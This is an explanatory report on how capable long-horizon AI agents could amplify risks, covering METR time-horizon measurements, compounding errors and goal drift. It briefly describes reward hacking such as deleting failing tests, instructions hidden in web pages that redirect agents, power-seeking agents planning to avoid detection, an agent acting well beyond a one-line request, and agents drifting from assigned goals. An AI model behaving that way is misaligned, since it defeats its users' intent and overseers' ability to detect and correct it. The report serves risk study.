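# How highly capable, long-horizon AI agents would amplify existing AI risks

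## What is a highly capable, long-horizon AI agent, and what does it mean to amplify a risk?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, usually through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a computer program searches the program's files, changes some of them, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again, possibly without anyone checking its work until the end. Developers have built agents for programming, research, customer service and controlling robots. As agents take on harder and longer tasks, many researchers expect them to amplify the risks that AI already poses, from damaging mistakes and misuse to the possibility that people lose the ability to correct or stop a system. Whether those researchers are right depends partly on the meanings of "agent", "long-horizon" and "risk",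 which people use loosely.

### From language model to agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text how to continue any text it receives. By itself, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools (such as a web browser or a command line for running programs), a memory, and code that connects these to the model. Researchers call these additions scaffolding (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

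The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a text that contains the user's instruction, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output includes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the model runs again on the longer text. This continues until the output marks the task as finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or length. On long tasks, the record can become too long for the model to process at once, so agents need a memory where they can save notes to read at later steps.

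In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how far this loop can take an agent beyond a short instruction. He had noticed a stray scrollbar in a web application he was writing. He gave a screenshot to an agent running Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, asked it in one line to look for the cause in the outside code the application relies on, and left. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening a window in his Firefox browser and navigating to the faulty dialog. It then opened a test page in Safari and ran a script that listed every window on the screen to find the right one. Willison had not told it to use a browser, and had been fairly sure that it could not control one in that way.

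Developers train models for such work partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward, such as a point each time a program it writes passes its tests. The reward is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by deleting the failing tests. Misalignment is a broader term for any case in which a system pursues goals, or displays behaviour, that its developers and users did not intend.

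### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Writers on AI risk use "long-horizon" to mean at least three different properties, and an argument that relies on one of them may fail for a system that has only one of the others.

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the standard figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates from time to time. METR hires professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent works, since agents typically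 finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour (work in which each step must wait for the one before) that an AI can replace half the time.

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it weighs outcomes when choosing an action. A game-playing program that weighs only the next few moves has a short horizon, while an agent that accepts a loss this month for a gain next year has a long one, regardless of how difficult its work is.

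Unattended running time is how long an agent works before a person looks at what it has done. It depends as much on the people who deploy the agent as on the agent itself, and they can now make it very long. For example, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions.

Suppose an agent receives a thousand unrelated mathematics problems on a Friday evening, each of which would take an expert an hour, and solves them one after another until Monday with nobody watching. Its unattended running time is more than two days. But the job requires a time horizon of only about an hour, because METR counts the list as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which a manager could split among a thousand workers. The planning horizon can be just as short, since nothing the agent does on one problem affects the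 next.

Conversely, a recommendation system can have a long planning horizon and still be unable to do ten minutes of a programmer's job. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses recommendation systems that companies train by reinforcement learning to raise long-term measures such as user engagement. This training gives the system an incentive to change what users like or believe, because those changes may lead users to click more later.

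The systems that cause the most concern are highly capable and long-horizon in all three senses. Parts of that combination already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written so that a computer can check each step. The parts of a proof that size depend on one another, so a result that one agent gets wrong is useless to the agents that need it.

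### How much of an agent?

No sharp line divides agents from other software. Chan and colleagues therefore avoid a yes-or-no definition and name four marks, each of which makes a system more of an agent the more strongly the system has it:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that people have given it without their specifying how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
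- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as though its designers had built or trained it to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, selects and reads the papers, follows their references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user neither has to nor can specify which papers matter. The increase in agency is mostly in underspecification. Directness of impact stays modest as long as someone reads the review before acting on it, but it would rise sharply if the system were allowed to publish its reviews or order drugs based on them, even with the same underlying model.

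Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree for two reasons. First, philosophers tie the word to intentions, sociologists to the social structures that limit a person's choices, and reinforcement learning researchers to the pursuit of reward. Any cut-off would therefore start a dispute about definitions before anyone had discussed harm. Second, the marks of agency also come in degrees and matter most in combination. A factory robot, for example, may run for a long time with no operator, but it stays in the factory and affects only the product it is making, so Chan and colleagues class it as autonomous but not as an agent.

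In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues likewise saw no clear line between agents and the chat models of their day. They rate a system's "agenticness" by the complexity of its goal, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and its ability to carry on without supervision. They distinguish agenticness from capability. A model may answer hard questions very well and take no action, although better performance can make it practical to use a model as an agent where it was not before. "Highly capable" and "long-horizon" are thus separate conditions, even if progress on one tends to help the other.

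Some critics object to calling software an agent because, they argue, the word hides the people who built it and are answerable for it. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but don't think it rules out the word. Developers can be responsible for what an agent does, just as an employer can be liable for harm caused by an employee it hired negligently. Chan and colleagues chose the word to counter the belief that developers fully control what a trained system does.

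A boundary is still useful for some purposes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), uses the term "APS systems" for systems that might take power from humanity if their objectives were wrong. The name comes from three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if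 it had more computing power or tried to prevent people from turning it off, and would use the answer in its plans.

AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it models only the game. A language model that only writes a good business plan on request does not plan in this sense, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

Carlsmith does not require an APS system to have long-term objectives or to keep planning between tasks. An APS system can therefore have a short planning horizon, unlike the "long-term planning agents" that Michael Cohen and colleagues would regulate as a separate class. Carlsmith also acknowledges that his capability threshold is imprecise and includes some systems too weak to be dangerous. He considers confusion about the concept of agency one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

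### Existing risks, and what amplifies them

Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk factor as a condition that can increase either. Long-horizon agents therefore amplify a risk if they increase the probability or severity of a harm that AI could cause without them. This report considers four kinds of harm.

In an accident, a system fails and causes harm that nobody intended. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only have suggested the flight, and the user could have ignored it. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that agents act on their own, which leaves people less chance to step in before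 a failure does damage.

Misuse covers harm that people do on purpose with AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Agents add a variant in which someone other than the developer or user hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They report that experts disagree widely, with some considering such cases implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously as a possibility.

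Society at large can be harmed without any single system failing obviously. Possible examples include unemployment and the decay of people's own judgement. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, through decisions that each looked minor. Many agents could cause this kind of harm faster. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into bad results overall.

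A small calculation shows how an accident risk can grow even while the technology becomes more accurate. All the figures are invented. Take expected harm, the average loss over many repetitions, to be

expected harm = actions × chance of a fault per action × share of faults not caught × loss per fault

and compare a chatbot, whose user reads every answer, with an agent that works mostly unobserved and has access to files and money.

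| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a fault per action | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Share of faults not caught | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Loss per fault | $100 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm | $1 | $3,500 |

The agent errs half as often per action as the chatbot, but it still makes five faults on average. Three or four of them go uncaught and cost $1,000 each, while the chatbot's user suffers one uncaught fault in about a hundred such runs. The agent's larger number of actions explains only part of the gap. Its expected harm per action is 35 cents, compared with the chatbot's one cent, because its faults more often go unnoticed and cost more when they do. To bring the total back down to $1 through accuracy alone, the agent would have to make no more than one fault in seven million actions.

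The result depends on the figures used, and greater capability can lower the terms as well as raise them. An agent that tests its own work, as Willison's did, may catch faults that a tired human reader would miss, and a company can cap the loss by requiring approval for every purchase. The formula also leaves out benefits. Ten thousand actions may get a lot of work done, and a user might reasonably accept $3,500 of expected loss for work worth far more. Shavit and colleagues expect agenticness to act as an "impact multiplier" for AI's good effects too.

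The calculation has two larger gaps. First, it treats faults as independent, assuming that an early mistake makes later ones no more likely or damaging, which is doubtful when each step builds on the last. Second, it leaves out deliberate action by the system. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup, with a capable agent that seeks power. The share of faults not caught would no longer be a fixed number, because such an agent could plan to avoid detection.

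## How long a task can AI agents complete today?

How long a task AI agents can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about an even chance in METR's tests of completing a software task that takes a skilled human 12 hours. The tests could not reliably measure the stronger models that followed. But when OpenAI researchers give agents parts of their own work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is closer to two hours. Arguments that agents amplify AI's risks often start from how fast METR's figure has grown, so it matters how METR measures it and how well it applies to ordinary work.

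### METR's method

To set the human times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from skewing the result too much. For three people who took 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's value instead.

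Next, the agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. A program scores most of the results. Software and staff flag any runs that look like reward hacking, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

The curve that METR fits to these scores is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

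ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p is the agent's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of length counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

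Suppose an invented agent makes 30 runs at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 30 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 28 | 93% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 2 | 7% | 6% |

A curve with α = 4.16 and β = 0.69 matches these results closely. With those values the formula reduces to p = 64 / (64 + t), with t in minutes, so each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The agent's 50% time horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is 64 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes.

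The gap between those two points can also be wide in real data. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The lengths shrink much further at higher reliability. The invented agent's curve reaches 99% at about 39 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been very similar.

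An agent with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Rerunning an agent after it fails therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

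### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an employee does in a day. METR's tasks come with everything needed to solve them, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It thinks an expert who already knew the project would probably need less time.

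The tasks are also unusually clean, in that a program can usually score the answer. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to add to a product, and in later work agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

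Finally, the tests mostly cover technical tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single figure for "how long AI can work" would average over very different abilities, so we can't infer from it what share of jobs agents could take over.

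### From minutes to days

In its first estimate, published in March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR used 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a horizon of only about an hour, but the shortage of long tasks made the estimates for stronger models later in 2025 very uncertain.

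In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the tests to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take, so the top of the scale rests mostly on judgement. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months. Since 2023, however, the new tests gave a doubling time of 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old tests. For models since 2024, the figure was 89 days.

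Some of this acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes on the old tasks to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, which made the trend steeper.

The table gives 50% time horizons on these tests. The first five rows are METR's January figures, from before METR corrected its calculations in March 2026. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

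| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
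| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last range is so wide because Opus 4.6 failed too few of the test tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the tests nearly saturated. In January, Cotra's median forecast had been 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative, but added of the 12-hour estimate, "I don't take the specific number literally". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

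On 20 November 2026, METR released a new set of tests, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In the updated trend, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold for a seven-month doubling time.

If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.6 came out, a rough projection puts it at about 80 hours, or two working weeks, by early December 2026. With the error range for Opus 4.6 included, it could be anywhere from about 36 to 450 hours. The projection also combines a starting level from the old tests with a growth rate from the new ones, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and only for the clean kind of task.

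### Tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. If this training drives much of the recent growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

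METR's November tests include some of this harder work. In one task, agents designed new tests of AI ability, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

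The models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating seems at odds with the report that no design was useful, and a few grades from expert reviewers are too little data to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

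Other evidence supports this. The research group Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that work whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, on real tasks from the organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

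These results limit what we can infer from a two-week horizon on software tasks. An agent might carry out a long technical plan well but still choose a poor plan or fail to notice that its result is useless. That combination poses a greater accident risk than plain incompetence, because an agent that can't finish anything does less damage with a bad idea.

### Is human time a good yardstick?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve and fitting it to METR's data. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes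 to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. To check that the departure from a straight line was real, they fitted the curve on some groups of tasks and predicted results on others. Their method had a better average score than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used.

The criticism changes the estimates most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and barely changes them for the strongest models in the data. Nguyen and Fithian also accept the exponential trend. Their more serious warning is about the future, because tasks longer than those in METR's data, which stop at about 30 hours, may not follow the same line. If the curve flattens again somewhere beyond a day, an increase from 40 hours to 400 could reflect a small gain in ability. If it steepens, even a small increase in hours could reflect a large gain.

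Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not predict AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where the correlation between the two was low, and a study of a broad range of economic tasks with a similar result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which analyzes AI performance on a collection of mathematical programming problems, likewise treats METR-style horizons as useful summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the tasks and people chosen for comparison and don't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down.

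Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. METR in effect responds to this problem by using hours, which mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. But multiplying the hours by the same factor doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows.

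The doubling time holds up better than the horizons themselves. In a re-analysis of METR's data published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.
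- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Otherwise, the evidence supports rapid growth on these tasks much more firmly than it supports any particular number of hours.

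### The gap with real work

Companies that build AI agents can measure how often the agents complete real work for their staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend. For 1 September 2026, he used a projection that the leading models would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

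However, the 26.7 hours comes from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units. METR did not measure it, and an error in the conversion would enlarge or shrink the gap. When Naam matched the projection to the models the companies used, the ratios fell but were still very large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

OpenAI published its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length, counting only jobs that agents completed without human help. These rates allow a rough check on Naam's claim. The last two rows below come from placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

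| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon in October is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's ratio. It has barely changed since March, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The agents got much better at long jobs that they used to fail, but did not become dependable on short ones. Naam's argument is therefore strong on reliability but weaker as a claim that progress in general has been slow. However, the 80% values lie far outside the two ranges, and fitting a curve to only two points leaves no way to check whether it is the right curve.

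OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents. If people give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress. Success rates also varied by type of job. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models for users.

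Naam lists some objections to his comparison, including that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of OpenAI's and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at the 80% success level. If a quarter of the short jobs that staff hand over can't be done as described, no agent can complete 80% of them. METR, by contrast, removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring when it finds them.

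Human help also accounts for some of the difference. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs one correction during a three-day job may save its user most of three days, but the job counts as a failure in a measure of unassisted work.

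METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote, warning on its own page that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The dispute is mostly over what people conclude from the chart. Anyone forecasting that agents will soon run a company's research alone needs the figures for messy work, where agents still fail about half the time on jobs of a few hours. For some dangerous uses, METR's figure may be the better guide. Breaking into a computer system has a clear goal, an agent can often tell whether it has succeeded, and an attacker can try many targets and needs to breach only some of them.

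## Do small errors grow over a long task?

An AI agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because each additional step is another chance to go wrong. How quickly the risk of failure grows depends largely on whether the agent can notice and undo its errors, and on whether one error makes the next more likely.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error anywhere ruins the result. If errors are independent, the agent completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is the n that makes pⁿ equal to 0.5:

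n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and a task of about 693 steps if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Replacing 0.5 in the formula with another overall success rate gives the task length for that rate.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
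| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic lesson from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of the tasks people can give an agent keeps growing exponentially.

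The formula also implies that any agent with a high p will make about 0.7 errors, on average, in a task at its 50% length. If people respond to a tenfold drop in the error rate by delegating tasks ten times as long, the same share of them will fail as before, and each failure can spoil ten times as much work.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

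This one-parameter curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. It implies that an agent's 90% horizon is about 1/7 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about 1/69. If horizons double every seven months, each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, for example) takes about two more years.

People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier failures, though he noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

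Agents don't quite fit it either. A constant rate makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a curve with one more parameter, k:

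chance of success = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives back the half-life model, and a smaller k means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37. The curves differ a great deal away from the 50% point:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
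|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes at a constant failure rate and about 37 seconds at k = 0.6. Ord considers 99% horizons very uncertain because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new one, and the two curves differ most for very short and very long tasks.

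Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving the first hour of a task, because they compare different tasks instead of following one task through time. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of length, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. Most of the risk seems to lie in the first hour because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, but the failure rate is constant within every task. Zhao also proves that curves of the kinds METR and Ord use are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during a task.

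Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using a task in which a program could check every step. In all four, asking a model for twice as many steps lowered its average accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The biggest cause seemed to be that the long version's instructions had to include longer lists of data. So even the opening steps of a long job may be harder than the same steps in a short one, in which case an agent's record on short jobs would overstate how well it does on long ones.

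### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

The pⁿ model assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, but agents can go back and fix errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to about 693, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

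In their original study, METR's researchers compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when their environment gave them no clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, likewise reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves without some outside source of information. A programming agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong, but an agent that makes a mistaken assumption in a market analysis may get no error message.

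An agent can also try to fix something that already works. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four cases in which an agent stopped a training run because it believed the run had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agent had mistaken total processor time, which adds up the time used by many processors, for elapsed time. In two of 27 trials with another set-up, the agent shut itself down with a command meant to stop other programs.

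Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make later errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

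To find out why accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns, sometimes correcting every answer and sometimes inserting errors. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of error-filled text tends to contain more errors. Making the models larger did not remove the effect.

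Training models to reason before answering kept earlier errors from causing later ones. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which developers train by reinforcement learning, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

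This simple kind of self-conditioning is therefore a weak reason to expect small errors to grow in today's best agents. Adding numbers is also an unusually narrow task, with one right answer at every step and no reward for fixing earlier mistakes. But an agent's record of its earlier work can mislead it in subtler ways, including about what it is supposed to be doing.

### Losing sight of the goal

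An agent might carry out every step competently and still end up pursuing a different goal from the one it was given, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, while news articles and emails from stakeholders favored another, such as cutting emissions. None of the messages directly ordered the agent to change its goal. The drift score ran from 0, for an agent that invested just as it had without this pressure, to 1, for complete drift.

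When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the models to treat profit as their only goal and ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Most models switched back less completely after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep the old investments than to make new bad ones, which suggests that drift may be easier to detect by checking what an agent fails to do.

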